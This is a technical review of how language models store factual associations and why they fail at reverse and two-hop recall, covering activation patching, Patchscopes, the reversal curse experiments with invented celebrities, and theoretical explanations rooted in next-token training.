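# Stored facts that language models cannot combine or recall in reverse

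## Stored facts and the ways of testing them

A large language model is a neural network that learns facts as it is trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given "The performer of Imagine is", a capable model continues with "John Lennon". The prompt does not contain that name, so the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) must hold some link between the song and Lennon.

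A language model can store a fact without being able to use it reliably. A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question whose answer is A, a failure that researchers call the reversal curse. A model can also answer two questions correctly but fail a question that combines them, unless it first writes out the intermediate step. These failures make models hard to evaluate, because testing only their answers may miss facts stored in the weights, while examining only the weights may overestimate what they can do.

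### One pass through the network

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network turns each token into a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and LLaMA 3 70B has 80. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

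Each layer adds two updates to the state. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write this as a plain sum, which in words is:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention moves information between positions, but each token can use only its own state and those of earlier tokens. The update for "is" can use the states of "performer" and "Imagine", but the update for "Imagine" can't use the state of "is". The feed-forward part of the layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model scores the final state of the last token against every entry in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

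Each pass through a language model produces one token, such as "John". The model appends it to the input and runs all its layers again to get "Lennon". Tokens cannot draw on later ones, so the second pass recomputes the earlier tokens' hidden states exactly as they were, and the only new input is the token just written. It therefore matters a great deal whether a model writes down an intermediate result.

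The feed-forward layers are where most accounts of stored facts begin. A feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming state, K and V are matrices of weights, and f is a simple function, typically one that sets negative numbers to zero. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating each row of K as a key and the matching row of V as its value. The layer multiplies the state by every key, and the stronger the match, the more of that key's value it adds to the output.

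Researchers tested what the keys match by sampling 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer and collecting the 25 training snippets that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as text ending in a time range or text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, the word a value ranked highest matched the actual next word of its key's strongest snippet at most about 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance. A typical input also activates hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the combined output ranks highest a word that no single value ranks highest. "Lookup" is therefore a convenient name for a process that differs from reading a single row that pairs "Imagine" with John Lennon.

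### Tools for reading and altering hidden states

The logit lens applies a model's output step, which normally comes only after the last layer, to a hidden state from a middle layer. This produces a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. The method works badly in early layers, and Lincroft and colleagues warn that information the model uses later may never reach the top of the list.

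In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) copy a hidden state into a second pass on a different prompt that leads the model to put the state into words. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the text generated from successive layers was first about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. The layers that run after the copy can add information of their own, so a successful reading proves that the model can get from this state to the fact, but not that the state contained all of it.

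Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects a model's answer. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves a hidden state, and inserts it at the same place in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that state carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters. Putting a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether the state is sufficient for the right answer, while putting a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. A component can be sufficient but not necessary if another component can do the same job.

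Attention knockout stops one token from attending to another across a range of layers. If the right answer then becomes less probable, information was moving between those tokens in those layers. Some of it may already have moved in earlier layers, a problem that Geva and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 study and reduce by blocking several layers at once.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

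Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied a form of activation patching to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran it again with random noise on the tokens of "The Space Needle", and then repeated the noisy run while restoring one clean hidden state at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring only the feed-forward part of a layer recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention part recovered 1.6.

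They then tried to change a fact by treating one feed-forward layer as a key-value store and altering its weights so that the key for "Space Needle" returned "Paris". Edits of this kind produced the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time on a standard set of 10,000 test records. This is strong evidence that feed-forward weights can hold a fact, but weaker evidence that the model had stored the original fact in that layer.

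The 2023 study by Geva and colleagues traced the remaining steps of recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. In their account, applied to the Imagine prompt, early feed-forward layers add many things associated with the song to the state at "Imagine". Information about the relation, "performer", reaches the last token. Attention in the upper layers then uses the relation to extract one attribute from the state at "Imagine".

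The loading step depends heavily on the feed-forward layers. Cancelling the early ones cut the share of subject-related words readable from the subject's state by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30 per cent. For the last step, blocking attention from the final token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Before attention extracted the right attribute, it ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words read off the subject's state, so the state holds many candidates and the relation plays an important part in selecting the answer.

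More recent studies complicate this account. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still treat it as the canonical picture but add that several mechanisms at different positions contribute to the same answer. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the feed-forward result for GPT and LLaMA models but found that the earliest attention layers contribute more in Qwen-based models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity before the model can answer. For most facts, this set contained several layers, often not adjacent, and there was at least one alternative route through deeper layers. They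 suggest this is why the best place to edit a fact is often not where tracing locates it.

Nobody can say exactly where a model stores the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine". Storage capacity does not seem to be the problem, since *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites several studies in which trained models stored facts at the best rate that theory allows as the number of facts grows. Revised accounts of retrieval still hold that it starts from the entity in the prompt and ends at one of its attributes.

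### Forward, reverse and two-hop questions

These experiments represent a fact as a triple of source entity, relation and target entity, such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). A forward question follows the order in which the model learned the fact. If the training text read "Imagine was performed by John Lennon", then "The performer of Imagine is" is a forward question.

A reverse question asks for the entity that came first, here the song. "Which song did John Lennon perform?" is a poor test because Lennon performed many songs, so a model could correctly name another one. A fair reverse question has only one correct answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model may correctly state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. Famous pairs are also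 hard to test because a model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen Lennon and "Imagine" in both orders, so a correct reverse answer may be forward recall of another sentence.

A two-hop question requires two facts in sequence. The running example, from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first fact links Imagine to John Lennon, and the second links Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which the question never names. Testers can count a wrong answer as a failure to combine facts only after checking that the model answers both single questions correctly. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions passing this check that the model still gets wrong.

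A model might answer "Yoko Ono" without identifying Lennon as the performer of "Imagine", because she is a famous spouse and her name often appears near the song's. To catch this, Biran and colleagues gave each model two truncated prompts, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and excluded the question if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either. This removed between 10 and 14 per cent of the 82,020 two-hop questions they had built from Wikidata, depending on the model. A raw two-hop score would have counted those cases as successful combination of facts.

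The same two-hop question is a different task with and without chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Without it, the model must find Lennon and then Lennon's wife within the layers of a single pass, because the first token it writes has to be "Yoko". Researchers call this latent reasoning. With chain of thought, the model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon". Lennon's name is now part of the input, so the next lookup can start from it at the first layer, as it would for a one-hop question about Lennon.

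### Why a readable fact looks like an ability in waiting

Suppose a model fails the two-hop question, but Patchscopes decodes "John Lennon" from its hidden state at "Imagine", and the model names Lennon's wife when asked directly. It is natural to conclude that the model has everything it needs and that a better way of asking would bring out the answer. Evaluators call bringing out an answer in this way elicitation.

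There are good reasons to expect elicitation to work. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that researchers have repeatedly drawn hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. Ghandeharioun and colleagues raised accuracy on a set of two-step questions from about 20 per cent to 50 per cent by moving hidden states around, without changing the weights. Chain of thought reached about 36 per cent on the same questions.

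Being able to decode a fact from a model's internal state does not show that the model can use it. A printed phone directory contains the owner of every number, but it is sorted by name, so a person who has only the number must read it from the start or find another directory sorted by number. Similarly, decoding "John Lennon" from a state shows that the first lookup worked, but it does not test whether any later layer can use that state to retrieve his spouse. The researcher also chooses which state to read and at which layer, a choice the model lacked.

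### Four levels of access

Knowing what it takes to get a model to produce a fact is more informative than knowing only whether its weights contain that fact. The literature has no agreed scale for sorting this evidence, and the levels below are this report's own.

| Level | What it takes | With the Imagine facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct recall | The question alone | The model answers "Yoko Ono" with no words in between |
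| 2. Recall with more computation at answer time | The same weights, used for longer | The model writes "John Lennon", then answers |
| 3. Access after training that teaches the skill | Changed weights, from practice on other facts | The model practises two-hop questions about other songs and singers, then answers this one |
| 4. Access only once training teaches the answer | Changed weights, from text that contains the missing answer | The model answers after reading that the performer of Imagine was married to Yoko Ono |

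Levels apply to individual questions rather than to a model as a whole, so the same network can be at level 1 for the performer of "Imagine" and at level 4 for a reverse question about an obscure song.

At levels 1 and 2, the model's existing weights are enough to produce the answer. AISI's examples of elicitation, such as better prompts and picking the best of several attempts, mostly belong at level 2. Some of its other examples, such as internet access, can give the model the fact, in which case a correct answer is no evidence that the model had stored it. Level 3 is contested. Training changes the model but never includes the answer, so the fact must have come from what the model had already stored. At level 4, a correct answer is no evidence that the original fact was of any use, since the model could have learned the new sentence from scratch.

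Levels 3 and 4 can look identical in a results table. They differ in whether the experimenters kept the tested answers out of the training data, in every phrasing and both directions. Level 2 needs a similar precaution. An experimenter who tries hundreds of alterations to the hidden states and counts a success whenever one of them yields "Yoko Ono" has used the answer to choose the alteration. This shows that some alteration leads to the answer, but a model working on its own would still have to find it.

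## The reversal curse: what the experiments found

A fair test of reverse recall needs facts that appear nowhere else in a model's training data. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), whose paper *The Reversal Curse* gave the failure its name, had GPT-4 invent celebrities for this purpose. Daphne Barrington, for example, is the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". Each description fits only one person.

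### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues randomly divided the celebrities into three groups of 30. In one group, every training sentence put the name before the description, and in another the description came first. The third group's facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the original order, which made 900 short documents for each single-order group. The researchers then continued training finished GPT-3 models on this new text, a process called fine-tuning, and questioned them about the single-order groups using phrasings that were not in the training text.

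These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50 per cent score is partly a result of counting only exact matches. A description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. No similar effect explains the low reverse scores, since a model that guessed one of the 30 names at random would be right 3.3 per cent of the time.

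A model that scores zero may still have learned a link between description and name that is too weak to make the correct name its top answer. For facts trained with the name first, the researchers therefore also compared the probability of the correct name after the description with that of a random name from the same training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three training runs each. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the 12 runs, and in 11 of them the correct name was on average slightly *less* probable than the random one. With 30 names per run, the tests could have missed a very small effect, but probably not one large enough to be useful.

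GPT-3 could reverse a sentence in its prompt, but not one it had learned in training. Berglund and colleagues put the sentence about Barrington in the prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked for the reverse. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100 per cent in both directions, except for one score of 96.67 per cent for the smallest.

### Attempts to remove the effect

Much of the paper describes attempts to make the models succeed. The team tried 20 combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on Llama-7B, a model from a different developer. They included the paraphrases because earlier work had shown that rewording helps models generalise from a fact. They included the group of facts in both orders so that the models could learn from example that celebrity facts can be reversed (level 3 access, had it worked). They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights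 unchanged and trains only a set of vectors placed before the input. None of these attempts produced any reverse recall.

More data did not help either. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on a larger set of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each fact. On description-first facts, it scored 99.9 per cent in the trained order and 0.0 per cent in reverse. They ran this version only once, on the smallest GPT-3, so it is better evidence about paraphrases than about scale.

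Another experiment replaced the names and descriptions with instructions for answering questions. For instance, a model might learn to answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". One dataset put the question first in each instruction, and the other put the answer first ("Answer with … when you see …"). Each contained 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training text also included the question followed by its answer, which gave the models many examples of how to follow the instructions. The test used the remaining 100 pairs.

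Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters answered more than 80 per cent of these questions correctly when the instructions had put the question before the answer, but less than 7 per cent when the order was reversed. The researchers attributed those few successes to chance. The answers are related in subject to their questions, so a model that gives any plausible answer from its training will sometimes be right.

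### Tom Cruise's mother

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that models had learned in ordinary training. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33 per cent of the pairs. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it did not name Tom Cruise when asked for her son.

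The two percentages are less comparable than they look. The researchers asked the reverse question only about pairs that GPT-4 had supplied itself, so its forward score on those pairs is 100 per cent by construction. For the 33 per cent figure, they counted a reverse answer as correct if any of ten attempts was right, to allow for parents with several children. The average over single attempts was 28 per cent. GPT-4's developer may also have trained it to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower the reverse score even if the model remembered the facts. To check this, the researchers tested Llama-1 models without such training and found that they too were much better at naming the parent than the child.

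The main difficulty is that outsiders do not know what text GPT-4 was trained on, so the researchers call their conclusion tentative. They suspect that text which starts from the parent is scarce. An obscure name may also be a poorer cue than a famous one, and this design cannot separate that effect from the effect of word order. The Tom Cruise question is no longer much use as a test. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise* on the subject, part of an online course, notes that newer models tend to get it right and points students to the date of the study. The training data of later models may well include discussion of the example.

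The scores above are from 2023 models. The gap has since shrunk on real facts, to about nine percentage points for GPT-5 answering without written reasoning in tests by Calderon and colleagues, but it has not shrunk on invented facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) reused the fictional celebrities with Gemma 3 4B, a 2025 model, and its reverse accuracy was still near zero under ordinary next-token training. Berglund and colleagues expected roughly this difference between real and invented facts, because a large training set repeats useful information many times and in different orders, which masks the failure unless a fact is rare.

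### Evidence from other methods

Training on a few thousand short documents about invented people does not closely resemble how a model learns most of its facts. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary training in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much adding one text to the training data would change the probability of a given output. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", the most influential training texts contained both the phrase and the name, and the phrase consistently came first.

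To test whether order was responsible, the researchers wrote texts about invented people and substances, such as Zorald Pfaff, first President of the Republic of Astrobia, and Gleem, which is composed of hydrogenium and oxium. A reworded text kept its high influence as long as Pfaff's name came after his office, but its influence dropped sharply when the name came first. Deleting the office from the text did not change the remaining influence, so it must have come from the words "Zorald Pfaff" alone, not from their link to Astrobia.

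The same pattern appeared in translation. For a prompt asking the model to translate an English passage into Mandarin, the 100 most influential training texts mostly had the English first and the Mandarin second. Swapping the order generally cut a text's influence by a factor of ten or more. In one published example it fell less steeply, from 0.116 to 0.030, though that is close to the 0.020 that the Mandarin text scored with no English at all.

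Influence functions approximate only the effect of small changes around the finished weights, and Grosse and colleagues accept that a model might still learn to generalise across word orders through larger changes. The two studies at least have different weaknesses, because Berglund and colleagues measured real training on artificial facts, while Grosse and colleagues estimated the effect of training text on models that had learned from ordinary text.

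At about the same time, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided both problems by training models from scratch on biographies they had written of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name first, then their birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half, whose biographies were in the training text but who did not appear in the fine-tuning questions.

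When each person had five biographies in different wordings and sentence orders, accuracy on forward questions about the half of the people kept for testing averaged more than 96 per cent. On reverse questions, such as who was born in Princeton on 2 October 1996, accuracy was near zero, even when the question gave all six details and asked only for a first name. It did not improve when the full name was repeated in every sentence, when there were 50 times as many people, or when the models were 5.5 times the size. Accuracy rose only after Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some details came before the name. The question then follows the order of the training text, so it is no longer a reverse question.

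This is a stricter test than the one with celebrities, because the model practised reverse questions, with their answers, on 50,000 people. Too few examples therefore cannot explain the failure here, though the 30 facts that Berglund and colleagues supplied in both orders might have been too few. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models cannot perform inverse search at all. Berglund and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a negative result is hard to prove because an untried set-up might succeed. Their caution now seems better justified, because other training objectives restore some reverse recall.

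Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 as an illustration. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent of the time. It could find the Bible verse before a given verse, but only indirectly. It wrote down the given verse's number, say 9:5, subtracted one, and recalled the text of 9:4. This method depends on the many online Bibles in which numbers appear both before and after the verses, so each step follows an order the model has seen.

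People also have trouble with backward recall, such as reciting the alphabet from Z to A. Berglund and colleagues review some of the psychology research and report that they know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in language models.

### Multiple-choice questions and the place of the name

In the experiments described so far, the models had to produce the answer themselves. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, tested what happens when the answer appears in the prompt. They fine-tuned six open chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on the two single-order groups of invented celebrities. They then asked each question in two forms, open-ended and multiple choice with four options, where guessing scores 25 per cent. The table gives the range across the six models.

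| Order in training | What the question gives | Open answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Name | 5–11% | 24–28% |

The open scores measure how many of the right answer's words appear in the response, so a few per cent can come from chance overlap.

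The models showed the reversal curse when they had to answer without options. A model that had read "Daphne Barrington is the director of …" almost never produced her name unaided, but it usually picked her name from four options. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models grasp that the person and the description belong together but cannot recall backwards.

However, the models may have answered without any backward link in their weights. The options put Barrington's name into the prompt, so a model could answer by starting from each of the four candidates and recalling, in the trained order, what that person did. Lin and colleagues' data fit this reading well. When they told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, and the question gave only a description, the fact began with a name in 82 to 97 per cent of cases. Forward recall may also explain why Calderon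 and colleagues found reverse questions no harder than direct ones for newer models once options were given.

Models trained on the description first gave odder results. When asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies" without being given options, they nearly always correctly answered Uriah Hawthorne. When his name was one of four options, they did no better than guessing, although the question followed the trained order. In one example from Lin and colleagues, LLaMA2-13B was told to recall a fact before choosing. It wrote that Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, was the composer, and then chose him.

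Their explanation is that models tend to begin from names whenever a prompt contains them. If the training text always puts the description first, the model can recall nothing from the name, so the listed names mislead it. In tests on real celebrities, chat models that had received no extra training also started from a name in more than 90 per cent of the facts they recalled. An analysis of LLaMA2 found that names affected its final choice more than descriptions did in the middle and later layers.

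Longer training did not remove the bias. When Lin and colleagues raised the number of passes through the description-first data from 3 to 20, multiple-choice accuracy stayed around chance. Training on multiple-choice questions about a separate set of celebrities improved scores only for those celebrities. The researchers do not know what causes the bias, and they did not test the leading closed models for it. Even so, their results weaken the simple view that models can use a fact in the trained direction but not in reverse, because models trained on description-first facts could answer open questions about them but not multiple-choice questions.

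### When "B is A" does not follow from "A is B"

Sentences of the form "A is B" differ in whether they can be reversed. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" is an identity, which holds in either order because the description fits only one person. "Tereshkova was a cosmonaut" places her in a class with many members, so a model should not learn from it to answer "Tereshkova" whenever someone asks for a cosmonaut. Other relations have a direction. If A is the father of B, then B is the child of A, and simply swapping the names produces a falsehood. A model that reversed everything it read would make many such errors, so a high rate of reversal is desirable only for facts that allow it.

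Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, therefore treat "A is B" as shorthand and focus on whether a model can answer a valid reverse question, one whose answer follows from the fact it learned. For example, "Which country has Paris as its capital?" is valid after "The capital of France is Paris". By this standard, the invented celebrities are a sound test, but the celebrity parents are a weaker one because a parent can have several children. Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's questions also have more than one right answer, since two people may share a birthday, but that could not explain scores near zero when the question lists every detail.

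Berglund and colleagues raise another objection to their own result. A language model learns to predict what people write, so it need not state every consequence of what it has read. They reply that people often state the same fact in both orders, even within one document, so a good predictor that had seen "A is B" should assign a higher probability to "B is A". They found no such increase in the probability comparison.

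Models may also fail because they have not learned how relations such as "father" and "son" correspond. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, designed an experiment to separate this explanation from word order. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented families. For the people in the test, the text included "A is the father of B" but never "B is the son of A".

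To answer "Who is the son of A?", a model trained on "A is the father of B" must know that the two relations are inverses, but it can recall the names in the order it saw them, A then B. Under good training conditions the models got more than 95 per cent of such questions right. The training text directly answers "Who is the father of B?", but the model must recall the names in reverse order, and here accuracy was far lower. Zhu and colleagues found the same drop for symmetric relations such as "friend", where there is no inverse to learn, so the failure depends on the order of recall rather than the logic of the relation.

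Zhu and colleagues qualify the finding that models can reverse a fact in the prompt. Given the equivalent of "A is the father of B. B is the son of", a pretrained GPT-2 small supplied the right name only 6 per cent of the time. After further training on 50,000 samples of family text, its accuracy rose to about 99 per cent, with a sudden jump after 30,000 samples. Reversing a sentence in the prompt thus seems to be a skill that models learn from enough examples, and GPT-3 had evidently learned it. Zhu and colleagues built their text from a few templates and a narrow set of relations, and they did not repeat the comparison of forward and reverse questions on a model pretrained on ordinary text.

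## Why learning a fact in one direction leaves the other unlearned

Next-token training on "A is B" changes the weights that help a model predict B after A. The weights that would help it predict A after B are different, and this training barely changes them. The effect appears even in a model with a single weight matrix.

### One training step in a small model

Take a model that reads one token and predicts the next. Each token has a fixed vector of length 1, and the vectors of different tokens are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two of them is zero. The model's only weights are a square matrix W. It scores token y as the successor of token x by

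score(y after x) = xᵀ W y

and turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the total. Such a model is bilinear, because the score is linear in each of the two vectors.

Suppose the training text contains A followed by B. Training lowers the loss, −log p(B after A), by taking a small step down its gradient, which changes the matrix as follows:

W ← W + η x_A (x_B − x̄)ᵀ

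Here η is the step size, and x̄ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probability that the model currently gives each token after A. To find the change in the score of B after A, multiply the added term by x_A on the left and x_B on the right:

η (x_A · x_A)(x_B − x̄) · x_B = η (1 − p)

where p is the current probability of B after A. The score rises until p reaches 1. For the score of A after B, x_B goes on the left and x_A on the right:

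η (x_B · x_A)(x_B − x̄) · x_A = 0

The first bracket is zero because the two vectors are orthogonal. The same bracket appears in the score of every other token after B, so the step does not change any of the model's predictions after B.

If the vocabulary has four tokens and W starts at zero, each token initially has a probability of 25 per cent. One step with η = 1 raises the probability of B after A to about 48 per cent, and further steps take it towards 100. The probability of A after B stays at 25 per cent however long training continues. Training on other pairs in both orders, such as C and D, doesn't help, because it changes only the scores after those tokens.

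The token vectors of real models overlap slightly, so learning a fact in one direction does raise or lower the reverse score, but only in proportion to the overlap. The result also assumes that nothing forces W to be symmetric. If W were symmetric, the two scores would be equal, and learning a fact in one direction would teach it in the other. But a model trained on "John is tall" would then also learn nonsense such as "tall is John".

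### From one matrix to a transformer

That last example comes from *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* by Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that ran the experiments on invented families. They proved a version of the bilinear result for random vectors that are only nearly orthogonal, then a stronger one for a one-layer transformer. The transformer trains on three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. Most pairs can appear in both orders, but some appear in only one. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in a trained direction, but in the missing direction it never exceeds 1/M, the chance of guessing correctly at random from a vocabulary of M tokens.

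The proof assumes that every entity and relation is a single token, that the relevant weights start at zero, and that the model learns from one sentence at a time. It also assumes that the last input token does not attend to itself. When the input is "B ←", the model can therefore attend only to B, and the arrow has no influence on the prediction. Such a network could not apply the rule that one arrow is the inverse of the other, even if the training data made the rule obvious. The theorem shows that learning a fact forward does not automatically produce reverse recall, but it leaves open whether a network able to represent the rule would learn it.

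Zhu, Huang and colleagues also trained a 24-layer network, which does not have this limitation, on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. Over ten runs, it did no better than guessing on the 60 missing directions. Given one member of a pair, the network assigned the other a large score in every trained direction and a score close to zero in the missing ones.

A later proof in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) narrows the claim. It treats the weights of a one-layer transformer as the product of two matrices, which is closer to how real transformers are built. Trained only on forward facts, this network also scores the right reverse answer no higher than the wrong ones. But adding "A is A" sentences, which contain no information about who is paired with whom, steers gradient descent towards weights that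 contain the reverse links. The proof assumes that the vectors for a relation and its inverse point in exactly opposite directions. If that is roughly true of real models, the asymmetry comes from training on forward facts alone and not from left-to-right prediction itself.

### What next-token prediction leaves out

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the problem in terms of probability. The probability of seeing A and B together can be split, or factorised, in two ways:

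p(A, B) = p(A) · p(B given A) = p(B) · p(A given B)

The probability of A and B occurring together can be written as P(A)P(B|A) or P(B)P(A|B). These products are equal by definition, but a network that has learned the factors of the first won't necessarily produce the factors of the second. A model suffers from the factorisation curse if it assigns the same text different probabilities when it predicts the tokens in a different order. A text of ten tokens has more than 3.6 million possible orders, and next-token training covers only one of them.

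The forward probabilities determine the reverse answer through Bayes' rule: p(A given B) is p(A) · p(B given A) divided by the sum of the same product over every possible A. If the training text put names first, someone could therefore find the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" by running the model forward from every candidate name and comparing the results. But next-token training doesn't reward the network for doing this search in a single pass. A multiple-choice question that lists four names reduces the search to those four.

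If the order of prediction is the problem, training on text with its tokens reversed should not help when names have several tokens. "Daphne Barrington" would become "Barrington Daphne", and the model would still never have practised producing "Daphne Barrington" after the description. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with artificial pairs in which each half had two tokens. A model trained on both the text and its token-by-token reversal scored 100 per cent forwards and 0 per cent backwards. Reversing the order of the entities while keeping the tokens within each one in order solved the task. In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Wikipedia passages. It correctly answered 21 per cent of forward questions and about 5 per cent of backward ones, roughly the same as its backward score before fine-tuning.

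*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the cleanest evidence that the training objective matters. The researchers used GLM, a model that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks with the text on both sides visible. They fine-tuned it on facts about the invented celebrities, in statements that put the name first. With next-token prediction, the versions with 2 and 10 billion parameters both scored 0 per cent on reverse questions. With blank-filling, they scored 88 and 74 per cent respectively. The facts and starting weights were the same for both methods, so they can't explain the difference.

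Even so, Jeon and colleagues point out that the objective is only part of an explanation. Filling the blank in "[blank] is B" trains a model to produce A when B is on the right. The reverse question, "B is [blank]", puts B on the left, and it isn't obvious why training on one form should help with the other. They explain this for a one-layer model, in which B contributes α · Y(A,B) to the score of A. The stored quantity Y(A,B) measures how strongly B is evidence for A, regardless of their positions. Position affects only α, the blank's attention to B. Training on "[blank] is B" therefore strengthens Y(A,B), which the model can reuse for the reverse question as long as the blank still attends to B. Under a statistical assumption, they prove that attention in the two positions is positively correlated, but they acknowledge that nobody has established this assumption for practical models.

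In the small model's notation, next-token training writes only the entry from A to B, while blank-filling also writes the entry from B to A.

### Keys, values and one-way lookup

Research on how networks store facts suggests that these entries might be in the feed-forward layers. For example, a layer might hold a key for the performer of "Imagine" and a value that leads to "John Lennon". When the network reads Lennon's name, the layer compares the new state with its keys but not with its values. *DiffER*, a 2026 paper on text models that learn by filling in blanks, attributes the reversal curse to this one-way design, in which reaching a value does not activate its key.

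The equation behind Meng and colleagues' edits has the same one-way form. To make a layer return the value v for the key k, according to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), the edit sets its weights to

new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where Λ is a multiple of v − Wk, the gap between the wanted output and the current one, and C summarises the keys already in use. Like the training step in the small model, this adds the product of an input vector and an output vector. A query that has little in common with k gets almost the same output as before.

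An edit should therefore change the forward answer but not the reverse answer, and this is what happens. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same failure in diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order. An edit fitted to the forward question's key still failed on the reverse question, even though the architecture lets information flow in both directions.

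Models seem to store a fact and its reverse separately even after training has restored reverse recall. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models with two kinds of blank-filling and found that their internal states for a fact and for its reverse stayed far apart. They also trained a simple classifier to tell steps from a fact to its reverse apart from steps to other facts. In one kind of model it could not separate reversals from steps to unrelated facts, and in the other it mostly confused them with steps to other facts about the same entity. When the researchers never blanked out the source entity, reverse accuracy fell to 0 per cent on all three datasets where they could run the test. These results suggest that the models had learned the reverse as a second lookup, but the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link between the two directions remains possible.

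### One entity, two representations

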